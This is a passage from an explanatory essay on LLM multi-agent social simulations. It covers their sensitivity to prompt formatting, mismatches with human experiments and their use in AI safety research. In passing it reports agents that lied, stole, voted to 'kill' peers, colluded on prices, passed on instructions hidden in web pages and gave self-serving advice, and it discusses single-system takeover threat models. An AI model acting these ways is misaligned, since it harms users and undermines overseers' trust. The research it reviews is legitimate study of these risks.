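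The rerun withheld these numbers and let agents choose friends after talking to them. The broad pattern held, with both networks compatible with a power law (exponents of 1.90 and 2.13). The difference of 0.23 could easily be due to chance, but its interval, −0.37 to 0.84, also allows for a substantial difference. The rerun used 300 agents instead of 2,500 to save money, and a power law is harder to rule out in a small network. The agents' preference for popular names or numbers was evidently not needed to produce the pattern, which is another case of different rules leading to the same result.

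According to the paper's abstract, the reported phenomena "often vanish or reverse". The average results are milder. Social balance and belief in fake news fell considerably, herding weakened, messages decayed faster and the network kept its shape. Still, in four of the five cases, a choice by the researchers had produced a good part of the reported effect.

### When formatting changes the outcome

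None of those original prompts was neutral, so a careful researcher could have spotted the problem in most of them. Other influences are much harder to notice. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* tests changes that should not matter, in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

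Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, keeping the meaning the same. With GPT-5.2, switching from the paragraph to the list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points. The same switch changed cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2.

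*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, puts GPT-5.2's cooperation at 98.2 percent with the paragraph format and 23.0 percent with the list format, a difference of 75.2 points (interval 62.0 to 88.3). DeepSeek's largest difference between any two of the three formats was 7.7 points, so it was less sensitive to format than the other models but still affected.

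Testing the agents individually would have missed most of this effect. When GPT-5.2 played against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates, changing the format moved its cooperation by an average of 27 points. The effect was 48 points larger (33 to 62) when it played against another copy of itself, presumably because each defection provoked another. Interaction also increased the effect in Claude and Gemini, but reduced it in DeepSeek. So a researcher can't tell how fragile a simulated society is by testing one agent alone.

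Ye and colleagues found a less visible effect in a simulated social network with 100 agents. When GPT-5.2's personas were written in prose instead of bullets, the agents chose the same kind of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7 percent of the time, but directed it at the same target only 55.1 percent of the time. They interacted more often with agents from the opposing camp, and the final network was less divided. Checking only how often agents replied or reposted would have missed these changes.

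The team's two papers also report some conflicting results. In the earlier one, showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts strengthened the echo chamber, while changing how often agents were active had no significant effect. In the later one, how often agents were active had a significant effect, but the number of posts shown did not. The experiments may have differed in other settings, but the discrepancy suggests that robustness checks need repeating too.

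Sensitivity to the starting conditions can be reasonable. If a network begins with more ties between like-minded agents, a stronger echo chamber makes sense because the same might happen among people, and a researcher can limit the claim to networks of that kind. But there is no similar explanation for an outcome that changes with whether a persona description uses bullet points.

### Comparing simulated groups with human groups

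Bin Tareaf's benchmark, from August 2026, tests groups of agents for robustness and also compares them with published human experiments, because a robust result can still be wrong about people. It covers 9,115 runs with twelve freely available models. Most of the margins for the comparisons in the table below were narrow and set in advance.

| Measure | Human result | Models that matched it |
|---|---|---|
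| Cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | 20–50% | 0 of 12 |
| Contribution to a common pot, first round | 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Contribution to a common pot, last round | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Offer to a player who can reject it | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Gift to a player who can't reject it | 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Group agrees on a shared name | Always | 10 of 12 |
| Minority needed to overturn the shared name | 21–25% | 0 of 7 |

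The agents differ from people most clearly in the common-pot game. Each of four players receives 20 points per round and decides how many to contribute. Every contributed point returns 0.4 points to each player, so the group gains 0.6 points while the contributor loses 0.6. People typically start by contributing about half and give less over time as they see others holding back. Eight of the eleven models also started near half, but only one of the eleven reduced its contributions over the ten rounds, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start.

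Even the match in the first round is less impressive than it looks, because in two of the eight models the average contribution was practically the same in every run, at exactly half. These models may just be choosing the obvious number. A simple rule that bases each player's contribution on what others gave, with no language model, reproduced the human decline much better than nearly all the language models did. Under that rule, contributions fell from 48 percent to 7 percent.

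In human experiments, people contribute more when players can pay to punish others by taking away their points. Among the agents, this option had the opposite effect in four of nine models. It significantly lowered final contributions, in one case by 53 percent of the endowment. A researcher who used one of these four models to test sanctions would have concluded that they reduce contributions.

The findings held up in some checks but not others. Bin Tareaf separated changes in content, such as a selfish persona, from changes in presentation, such as the order of two options. Changes in content had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons, and changes in presentation did in 8 of 71. However, one presentation change, swapping the order of the two actions, lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points.

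Such results are easy to misread, as an experiment on naming shows. Twenty-four agents meet in pairs, and each proposes one of ten names, trying to match its partner. At first, every agent saw the names in the same order, and five models agreed on the first name on the list from the first meeting. The fixed order hid the negotiation and made the agreement look like recall of a known experiment. When each agent received its own shuffled list, the groups still agreed on a name, but took 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50, the fewest the test could register. The models did also share a preference for a particular name.

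A single author carried out this work, and most of the human data come from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel. The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the findings don't show how the largest current models would behave. But many published simulations also use small open models, and it isn't obvious that size alone would make models behave more like people. The largest model in the benchmark, with 32 billion parameters, came closest to people in one game and moved away from them in another.

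### What defenders of the method can say

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that the problems are tractable. The appeal of the method is clear, since researchers can run experiments without recruiting anyone and can test events that would be unethical or impossible to stage. (One of the paper's eight authors, Michael Bernstein, is also a co-founder of Simile.)

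The checks above partly support this optimism. Removing a leading instruction takes no extra effort, and shuffling a list of names took Bin Tareaf a few hours of computing. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests that researchers could prevent agents from recognising modern experiments by using models trained only on historical texts. Such models exist, but someone would still have to show that they make realistic agents.

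Larger checks can also be affordable. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of 100 agents that each interact 10 times per step for 100 steps. At 100 tokens (word fragments) of input and output per call, a run would cost about 5 dollars with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Running twelve variants thirty times each would cost 1,800 dollars. The strongest models and longer prompts would cost far more.

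Defenders also point out that every empirical method is sensitive to arbitrary choices, including surveys and laboratory experiments. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* accepts this, but replies that other fields have developed routine checks for their own sensitivities and this one has not. The reply seems right to me only in part—

it deals with arbitrary choices, but no check of robustness will make simulated contributions decline the way human ones do. That problem may also be tractable, but nobody has yet solved it for interacting groups in general.

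A simulation can also be useful without predicting anything. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes about 16 months of work with a university's emergency preparedness team. The team knew about conventional agent-based models but had never used them, because it doubted that the models captured enough of the local situation. It planned mostly from experience, starting from the previous year's arrangements, and did not promise to act on the simulation's results.

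The researchers simulated the graduation ceremony, attended by thousands of students, relatives and staff, and eventually used 13,000 agents. The agents moved through the venue and passed on information during emergencies. The team had to decide things like where to put volunteers, which exits to favour and how to word announcements. The simulations helped shape volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning.

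Li and colleagues attribute this to how they worked with the team. They started with scenarios the planners could check against reality, and used early, imperfect versions of the simulation to draw out knowledge the planners had never written down. For example, if simulated relatives wait at the wrong gate, a planner may remember that real relatives did the same last year. The simulation is then useful whether or not it is accurate, because the evidence comes from the planner.

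The study shows that one team found the simulation helpful, but not that a real crowd would move as the agents did or that the new procedures would save lives. Li and colleagues also mention the concern that concrete-looking output can give decision-makers false confidence, especially when real emergencies are too rare to correct it.

### Exploration, mechanism and policy

How much checking a simulation needs depends on what the researcher wants to claim. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* distinguishes three kinds of claim, which the table illustrates with invented examples about fake news.

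| Claim | Example | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Fake news might spread faster in close-knit groups. | The result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random starting point or model. |
| Mechanism | Fake news spreads because people trust whatever fits their views. | The result also survives reasonable changes to personas, memory, contacts, surroundings and measurements. |
| Policy | Warning labels would reduce belief in fake news by a third. | The most thorough checks of all, especially where a mistake could do serious harm. |

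An exploratory claim only proposes something to investigate, so a mistaken one does little harm if someone tests it before acting on it. The emergency planners work in a high-stakes field, but they used their simulation this way, relying on their own knowledge to decide which suggestions to adopt.

A stable outcome is not enough to support a claim about the mechanism behind it. Two runs may both end in an echo chamber even though different agents join it for different reasons. To identify the mechanism, a researcher has to vary the supposed cause and look at what the agents did, as Bin Tareaf did by shuffling the names. The original fake-news simulation could not support a claim about the mechanism because its prompt had supplied it.

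These checks are not enough to support claims about people. Different language models share many errors, so a result could hold across every change of model and prompt and still be false of humans. Bin Tareaf therefore reserves the highest grade on his scale for results that also match human data and arise through a similar process. None of his findings reached it. The formation of shared names reached the middle grade, and everything else remained exploratory.

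Policy claims about people most need evidence from human studies, preferably of a situation close to the one the policy would change. Claims about AI systems don't need it, but a result that depends on bullet-point formatting in one model still can't support a general statement about AI agents.

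## What is the case for using these simulations in AI safety?

AI safety researchers avoid some of the problems described so far because their agents don't have to behave like people. Their argument for simulated societies is roughly that most safety tests examine one model at a time, but some harms arise only when several systems interact. Researchers can't safely test for these harms on a real society, but they can in a simulation. The simulated agents run on the same language models that companies deploy, so running many of them together is partly an experiment on the real systems. Each step of this argument holds, with qualifications.

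### What tests of single models miss

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) states that most safety evaluations test models in isolation. Safety methods have the same limitation. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) describes them as controlling how one model responds to one input.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, examined 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, of how safely AI agents behave. Nine deal mainly with interacting agents, more than for any of the other nine kinds of risk they distinguish, so it is hard to call the subject neglected. But these nine benchmarks are narrow, since they all take place in closed environments where the agents have restricted tools, and none examines how one agent's failure spreads through a system in commercial use.

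More tests of individual agents wouldn't fill this gap. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), failures that arise from interaction often need time to develop and spread, so a question-and-answer test usually won't reveal them. The paper recommends running all the agents together, set up as their owners will deploy them, for many rounds in a controlled environment.

It is easier to show that a group of agents did something harmful than to show that their interaction caused it. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes four cases. The examples in the table are simplified.

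| What interaction does | Illustration | Comparison that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| It makes no difference | An agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page. | One agent alone fails just as often. |
| It makes the harm worse | The agent passes those instructions on to nine others. | One agent alone fails less often or does less damage. |
| It creates the harm | Harmless pieces of text form a dangerous instruction when agents combine them. | The harm disappears when the agents can't combine their work. |
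| The harm is itself a relation between agents | Two sales agents agree to keep prices high. | The group stays together, but the researcher changes how its members can interact. |

Researchers often leave these comparisons out. Yang and colleagues closely examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 21 works, a comparison with a single agent could show whether interaction mattered, but only six made one. In an overlapping group of 36, the harm had no single-agent equivalent, and only 12 of these works clearly varied the relation in question.

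SafeAgents, a benchmark that Li and colleagues describe, shows why it is useful to compare a group of agents with a single agent. On one set of tests, attacks succeeded 62.5 percent of the time against a single agent and 83.7 percent of the time against a group with a central coordinator. The group was less safe, but testing the single agent would have revealed most of this vulnerability.

Interaction can also reduce risk. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents can correct individual errors by voting. If five agents each make mistakes independently in 10 percent of cases, the majority is wrong in less than 1 percent. If they run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help.

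*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that an imperfect agent working with people can make a laboratory safer if it notices hazards that tired staff overlook, but that a test of the agent alone would count only its errors. Such cases contradict the idea that interaction is always dangerous, and they support testing whole systems.

### Partly an experiment

Some harms would be costly or irreversible in a real economy, so it makes sense to look for them in simulations first. But monitoring the interacting agents that companies are already deploying is another source of evidence. *The need for multi-agent experiments* (Soto, 2024) describes a range from sealed laboratory experiments, through experiments with some access to the outside world, to full deployment. More access makes an experiment more realistic but more dangerous.

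Most simulations contain none of what they study (a simulated epidemic has no virus in it, for example), but these studies include part of it. A simulated market with 100 copies of a commercial model contains the model itself. If two copies collude, real AI systems have colluded, even though the goods they were selling don't exist.

The customers, money and legal consequences are still invented, and the agents' instructions and tools may differ from those in commercial use. A finding applies to a real market only if these differences don't affect it. Even very small differences sometimes change the results, as they did in the Prisoner's Dilemma runs with reformatted personas.

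Soto expects AI agents to deal with each other far more than with the rest of the world, because they work so much faster than people. If so, researchers would have to simulate less of the outside world. Soto's prediction seems plausible for automated negotiation, but less so for assistants that take instructions from people all day.

### Three proposals

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Soto calls for experiments that approximate the deployment of AI across a whole society. Soto suggests starting with questions that researchers can already study using generative agents. Are the agents better off if they can make credible commitments or inspect one another's workings? How readily should a model help its users if some of them are malicious? Which change to an agent's dispositions would most improve everyone's welfare, and would it still help if only a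 minority of agents had it?

Soto prefers detailed simulations to purely mathematical models because some patterns may appear only in large, complicated settings. But Soto acknowledges that researchers can try only a few of the possible starting conditions. Ten design choices with two options each already give 1,024 combinations, or more than 30,000 runs if each combination must be run 30 times.

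*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) starts with small experiments. It applies Epstein's standard, that explaining a pattern requires generating it from individual behaviour, to harms such as collusion and the spread of false beliefs. The paper argues that existing research classifies or observes these harms without showing which conditions are sufficient to produce them. "Microphysics" means the local interactions among agents, which depend on who can address whom, what each agent sees and remembers, and whether agents act in turn or all at once.

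The method has five stages. Researchers choose a harm and state a precise hypothesis about the local rules that would produce it. They build a group of agents with those rules, vary the conditions to see when the harm appears, test ways to prevent it, and compare their results with data from systems in use. A good explanation has to generate the pattern and identify the process behind it, and evidence from real cases has to support that process.

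Their own example concerns herding, in which agents choose items because others did. Agents browsed a feed of 48 news items, reshuffled each time, while the researchers varied how many likes each item had and whether agents could see one another's likes. Position in the feed mattered most, with agents choosing almost exclusively from the first few items. Likes affected their choices only among those items.

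Pierucci and colleagues warn that an attacker who controlled the ranking could direct the attention of a whole population. But an agent can prefer the top of a page without other agents present, so a test of one agent would presumably have revealed this preference. This part of the result probably belongs in the first row of Yang and colleagues' scheme, where interaction makes no difference. The example also doesn't cover the last two stages, testing prevention and comparing the results with a real feed.

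The method is appealing in practice because designers can change the rules under which agents interact. For example, a platform can limit what its agents remember, which nobody can do with human voters. If a harm depends on agents seeing each other's choices, hiding those choices might prevent it without retraining any model. But this only works where somebody controls the platform, and agents that meet on the open internet may have no common designer.

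Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, want a new field of research. They regard societies of AI agents as a subject in their own right, distinct both from large collections of individual agents and from simulations of human society. A valid society, in their sense, has to meet four conditions:

- Each agent pursues its own objective, or its user's, even when this conflicts with the objectives of others. A team of coding agents that share one task does not qualify.
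- Common rules determine what agents may do and what happens if they break the rules.
- The agents reason and decide for themselves, unlike trading programs that carry out a fixed strategy.
- A large population interacts over a long period.

Lee and colleagues say that no existing system meets all four.

| System | Main strength | Where it falls short, according to Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
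| Smallville | Autonomy | The agents share cooperative goals, and there are too few of them. |
| AgentSociety | Scale | The agents have cooperative goals, and the designers fix the rules. |
| Experiments on shared conventions | Autonomy | The agents are nearly identical and choose between only two conventions. |
| Simulated markets | Conflicting objectives | Many have only two agents, which interact in a fixed way. |
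| Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | Scale | Outsiders can't tell how far users steer the agents or what goals they give them. |

Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, the second condition requires a platform to constrain its agents, and AgentSociety's fixed rules seem to do that. The conditions also exclude teams of agents under a single actor, which make up most current deployments, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Such teams can do harm too, so the four conditions are more useful for defining a field than for deciding which systems to test.

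Lee and colleagues would first turn each condition into settings that researchers can adjust. Autonomy, for instance, could be set by the number of actions open to an agent or the frequency of audits. Researchers would then try to give agents enough freedom to do something unexpected while keeping the society simple enough to trace the cause. The rules also have to work at scale, since a turn-taking system that suits a few agents may break down when thousands overload it with messages.

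The proposals differ most clearly on how large a simulation should be. Lee and colleagues don't count a small group as a society, and Soto expects some important dynamics to appear only in large settings. Pierucci and colleagues argue that a small, controlled experiment can identify a cause that would remain unclear in a larger simulation. Many published findings changed when researchers altered a prompt or the order of a list, so it seems wiser to start small and treat size as one of the variables.

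### Objections from within AI safety

Many AI safety researchers worry mainly about a single, highly capable system that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If one system could quickly become far more capable than all others, its properties would determine the outcome, and we would learn little from experiments on groups of weaker agents. Soto accepts that multi-agent work matters only if no system takes over in this way, if developers can make individual systems pursue the intended goals well enough, and if capable AI systems don't solve their coordination problems unaided. On the last point, Soto gives a 65 percent probability that systems loyal to their users would not automatically avoid catastrophic conflict.

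Soto's main reply is that nobody should be nearly certain of a sudden takeover by one system. Even if one system became dominant, earlier interactions among AI systems could influence what it was like. This is a reasonable answer for anyone unsure how AI will develop, but it won't persuade someone confident that a single system will take over. Tests of individual models also remain as important as before, because every multi-agent system can suffer the failures of its members.

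Another objection is that today's agents may not resemble later ones. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that developers will run more instances of a model in parallel as tasks become longer, and that these instances will often need to coordinate. Agents trained to work together might cooperate, and perhaps collude, better than today's agents.

Soto agrees that the agents of 2024 were not good enough to provide the necessary evidence, but wants researchers to build up the tools and experience they will need. This is a better argument for the methods than for the results, because researchers can repeat an experiment comparing one agent with ten whenever a new model appears, but a finding that a particular model colludes may be out of date within a year.

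Readers may also mistake a simulation for a forecast. The start-up Emergence ran seven identical simulated worlds for 16 days, each with different models, and subjected the agents to events such as phishing attacks. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026), a Bloomberg article, reports the results and mentions that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, earlier in the year. That attack is evidence that AI agents can harm a real company, while the vote to "kill" an agent is evidence of what one group did in a world that its designers had filled with threats. Because Emergence ran only one world for each set of models, some of the differences between the worlds could also be due to chance.

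When experiments are cheap, researchers can run many of them, which makes misleading results more likely. A researcher who runs 20 independent versions of an experiment with no real effect has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one "significant" result at the usual threshold. *Preregister Experiments with AI Agents* urges researchers to register their plans in advance, which would make it harder to report only the striking runs. Preregistration would not show that those runs resemble the real world. Soto considers showing this the biggest difficulty and expects some of the necessary assumptions to remain untestable. Pierucci and colleagues would not accept strong causal claims without a comparison with real systems.

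The research could also make agents more capable or easier to manipulate. Soto mentions the first danger when discussing open-ended simulated worlds, and Lee and colleagues list greater creativity among the possible benefits of agent societies. They also suggest that if shopping agents trust each other more than the platform, the platform could increase sales by showing them other agents' reviews. They note that the same research could help platforms identify and ban tactics that mislead agents. Which use becomes more common would depend largely on which is more profitable. As a modest precaution, Yang and colleagues describe in their review how attacks move through a system without giving step-by-step instructions.

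### How much collaboration is there?

Funders have begun to support this work, but there is little evidence that social scientists and AI safety researchers are collaborating on it. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Google.org announced a joint funding call worth up to $10 million. The first of its four priorities is building test environments, including virtual marketplaces and simulated ecosystems.

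Grants can reach 1 million dollars over one or two years, so the call would fund about ten projects at the maximum amount. Its selection criteria include relevant technical expertise but don't require a social scientist on the team. Applications closed in August, and the funders planned to announce the recipients in autumn 2026, so the call is not yet evidence of completed work.

Much larger sums go to other approaches. In September 2026, Canada and Germany gave 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, which is developing an AI system to monitor other AI agents (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

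Other signs of a common field are small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a University of Toronto project on how sanctions regulate groups of language-model agents, alongside grants on other subjects such as cybersecurity. The Cooperative AI Foundation held a summer school in 2026, which gave researchers interested in cooperation among AI systems a place to meet.

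Software and ideas have moved between the fields more visibly than people have. In *InterLab*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, Gavenčiak announced a toolkit for multi-agent experiments, and Soto points to Concordia, the library with a game master, as an early basis for large experiments. Pierucci and colleagues draw on Schelling, Granovetter and Epstein, and cite Larooij and Törnberg's review of validation. Lee and colleagues, who all work at KAIST in South Korea, also cite Granovetter, as well as *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, an earlier paper by Pierucci's group. These citations show that the researchers read work from other fields, but they are much weaker evidence of collaboration than a joint experiment would be.

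## What do experiments with groups of AI agents show?

No existing system meets all of Lee and colleagues' conditions for an AI society, but since 2024 researchers have watched smaller groups of agents agree on conventions, share a fishery, set prices and govern a town. How much researchers can learn about AI systems from these experiments depends largely on how many times each was run and whether the agents' interaction caused the result.

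### How a group agrees on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how agents arrive at a shared convention with nobody in charge. They used the naming game, which Bin Tareaf's benchmark also includes. A group has 24 agents, and the program repeats these steps:

1. It picks two agents at random.
2. It shows each agent ten letters in a freshly shuffled order, along with a record of that agent's last five meetings.
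3. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the meeting to both agents' records and picks another pair.

The prompt doesn't mention a group, so the agents can't be aiming for a name that everyone shares. Even so, groups settled on a single letter with all four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. They did so by round 15 with every model except Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The researchers ran most conditions 40 times.

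In a simple mathematical model, agents that remember past names and use them to guess the next one reach agreement along much the same curve, so this kind of agreement doesn't require a language model.

### A preference that first choices don't reveal

Some of the ten letters won far more often than others, although all ten are equally good names. The order of the list can't explain this, because the program shuffled it for every agent at every meeting.

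A group's preference sometimes comes from its individual agents. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A as their first choice, and the groups always settled on A. But when agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 chose from ten letters that did not include A, they showed no significant preference in their first choice, and their groups still favoured certain letters.

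Ashery and colleagues looked for the source of the preference by reducing the game to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 percent of the time, which is consistent with no preference. After one meeting, agents almost always kept a letter that had worked and dropped one that had failed, but they still favored neither letter. The preference appeared at the third choice. Each row of the table pairs a history with the same history with Q and M swapped.

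| First two meetings | Then chooses M | Mirror image | Then chooses Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played M and met Q, then played Q and met M | 84.8% | Played Q and met M, then played M and met Q | 45.1% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q and met M | 93.6% | Matched on M, then played M and met Q | 84.1% |
| Played Q and met M, then matched on M | 100.0% | Played M and met Q, then matched on Q | 99.6% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | Matched on Q twice | 98.9% |

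If an agent treated the letters alike, the two figures in each row would be the same. The largest gap is in the top row, where an agent that has failed with M and then with Q usually goes back to M, but one that has failed with Q and then with M goes back to Q less than half the time. Averaged over the eight histories, agents choose M 56.3 percent of the time, and nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50 percent comes from the top row. Because agents choose M more often, they also meet it more often, so it succeeds more often and the group tends to settle on it.

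Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias among agents that have none individually. That is true of agents with an empty memory, but the table shows a single agent's choices after particular histories. A developer could therefore find the bias by testing one agent with the right history, but would miss it by checking only first choices.

Letters carry no meaning, and nothing is at stake in choosing one. The study therefore doesn't show that groups of agents would similarly develop, say, a prejudice against some of their users. Ashery and colleagues propose studying conventions about gender and race next.

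### Stubborn minorities

A few agents that refuse to follow a group's established convention can sometimes change it. Ashery and colleagues started with groups in which every agent remembered only successes with one letter, then added agents that always played the other letter. In a comparable experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25 percent was enough to convert the rest.

The share of committed agents needed to change a group's letter ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67 percent with Llama 2 (16 in 24, a majority). These two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five and had a different time limit. Groups gave up the less favoured letter more easily, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned it without any committed agents.

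Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, asked a similar question about opinions. In one scenario, a congressional election, 104 agents exchange views and answer political questions on scales from 1 to 7. Five are extremists, whose prompts fix their answers at one end of each scale and forbid them to change their minds. The table shows how far the average answer moved towards the extremists' position, over three runs per model.

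| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.89 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 |

The averages include the five extremists, but even if all five had moved the full six points, they would have raised the average by only 0.29. Most of the movement must have come from the other 99 agents. Refusals don't explain Claude's smaller shift, since none of the models refused to take part.

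A bigger weakness is that Chen and colleagues compare the final ratings in the election scenario with those before the agents began to talk. A better comparison would be a group that talks without any extremists. Agents' opinions can drift in discussion even without extremists, as they did in the 595 runs by Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, and the direction depends on the model. Most of the groups in the election scenario moved a long way in the extremists' direction, but the experiment doesn't establish how much of that shift the five extremists caused. Chen and colleagues also say that extremists characteristically influence others more than others influence them, but here that follows from the prompt, which didn't allow the extremists to change their views.

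### Sharing a lake

Agents that share a resource face a harder problem than choosing a letter, because each gains by taking more than its share. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to test whether agents could avoid using up a shared resource. In its best-known scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses.

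Five agents share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish, and the fish they leave double each month. The agents can catch 10 tons each per month forever, since the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If they catch 12 tons each, they take 60 tons in the first month, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. Taking another 60 leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month.

Piatti and colleagues also tested the models in scenarios with a shared pasture and a polluted river. They ran each model five times in each of the three scenarios and counted how many of its 15 runs lasted a full year.

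| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 |
| Eight other models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 | 0 of 15 |

There were too few runs to rank the top three models reliably, because eight successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate of about 30 to 75 percent. The evidence that these three did better than the models that never lasted a year is much stronger, though all the models tested are now old.

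Without the monthly discussion, agents overused the resource by 22 percent. Groups survived four months longer on average when each agent was told, in one added sentence, how much everyone could take before the stock shrank. Many of the collapses therefore seem to have come more from poor foresight than from greed. When a deliberately selfish newcomer joined GPT-4o groups in the fourth month, the share of runs that lasted a year fell from 53 to 33 percent.

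### Writing laws and voting on them

The agents in the original fishing simulation could only talk, but *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets them pass laws. After discussing the month's catch, an agent may propose a law written as a short computer program. The law can cap catches, impose fines, move resources between members or expel someone. The software tests it on a copy of the simulated world and shows the agents a summary of its effects. If a majority approves, the law runs every month from then on.

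Each agent now needs seven units of fish a month and leaves the game for good if it runs out. Rehm ran each of eight models five times in every condition, so each figure is based on 40 runs. A run counts as a success if it lasts 12 months and no agent starves.

| What the lake can support | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents, with plenty to spare | 52.5% | 75.0% |
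| All five, but only if they save early on | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Eventually only four | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row looks large, but after a standard correction for testing several comparisons at once it could be due to chance (P = 0.21). Laws made no clear difference in the other two conditions. (The 52.5 percent is not comparable with GPT-4o's 53.3 percent in 2024, since the rules, the models and the definition of success all changed.)

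In the harshest condition, the lake eventually yields 28 units, enough to feed four agents. Expelling one member early would save the rest, and expulsions don't count as starvation. Across the three conditions, 17 percent of all proposed laws named someone to expel in their summary, but only 1.6 percent of those passed. Of the 118 such proposals in the harshest condition, 91 would have removed two or more agents, which is more than necessary.

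Rehm then took one law from a run and had individual agents vote on altered versions of it, collecting 2,382 usable ballots. When the law would expel an agent at once and the summary named that agent, 8 percent of voters approved. When the same expulsion would happen only in a later crisis, so that the summary showed nobody leaving, 55 percent approved. Delay made little difference for a harmless law. A version that raised the same agent's catch limit won about 60 percent approval when it took effect immediately and 63 percent when it was delayed.

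Two-thirds of those who voted on the delayed expulsion mentioned the removal in their explanations, so most had not overlooked it. Showing voters the full program lowered approval of both versions but didn't close the gap between them.

Agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves was equally easy to change. In the harshest condition, 34 percent voted for their own removal. Adding one sentence about duty to the community to the prompt raised this to 91 percent, while adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. A researcher who tried only one of these prompts might have reported that AI agents are selfless, or that they put their own survival first.

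Groups did better in the harshest condition if they began with 100 units in a common treasury, or if the models could reason at length before proposing and voting. Each change raised the success rate to 27.5 percent (11 of 40 runs), but the groups succeeded in different ways. Ten of the eleven successful groups with a treasury kept all their members by sharing out the treasury, while all eleven with longer reasoning removed some members.

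### When thinking costs energy

In Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, the scarce resource is the agents' own computation. Five agents, each running on a different small model, earn energy by answering exam questions and spend it on every token they generate:

```
energy spent = 0.015 · tokens · √(model size in billions of parameters)
```

A model with 4 billion parameters uses 300 units of energy to write an answer of 10,000 tokens, and one with 9 billion parameters uses 450. A correct answer to a medium question adds 500 units, so the smaller model has a net gain of 200 and the larger one only 50. An agent that runs out of energy stops until another agent donates some.

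Hansen and colleagues ran each setting five times for 30 rounds. In the competitive version, the three smaller agents stayed active throughout every run. The two larger ones spent more than they earned, even when the researchers removed the extra charge for size, because these models also generated more text. With only five models, it is hard to separate the effect of size from other differences, especially as both larger ones are Qwen models.

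When the prompt told agents to maximise the group's energy instead of their own, they began to revive inactive members, sometimes sacrificing their own survival to do so. The effect was large, but the agents were doing roughly what the prompt had asked. Their behaviour in the competitive version was less expected, as they rarely sabotaged each other when they could but sometimes advised others to take actions that benefited the adviser.

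### Cooperation over generations

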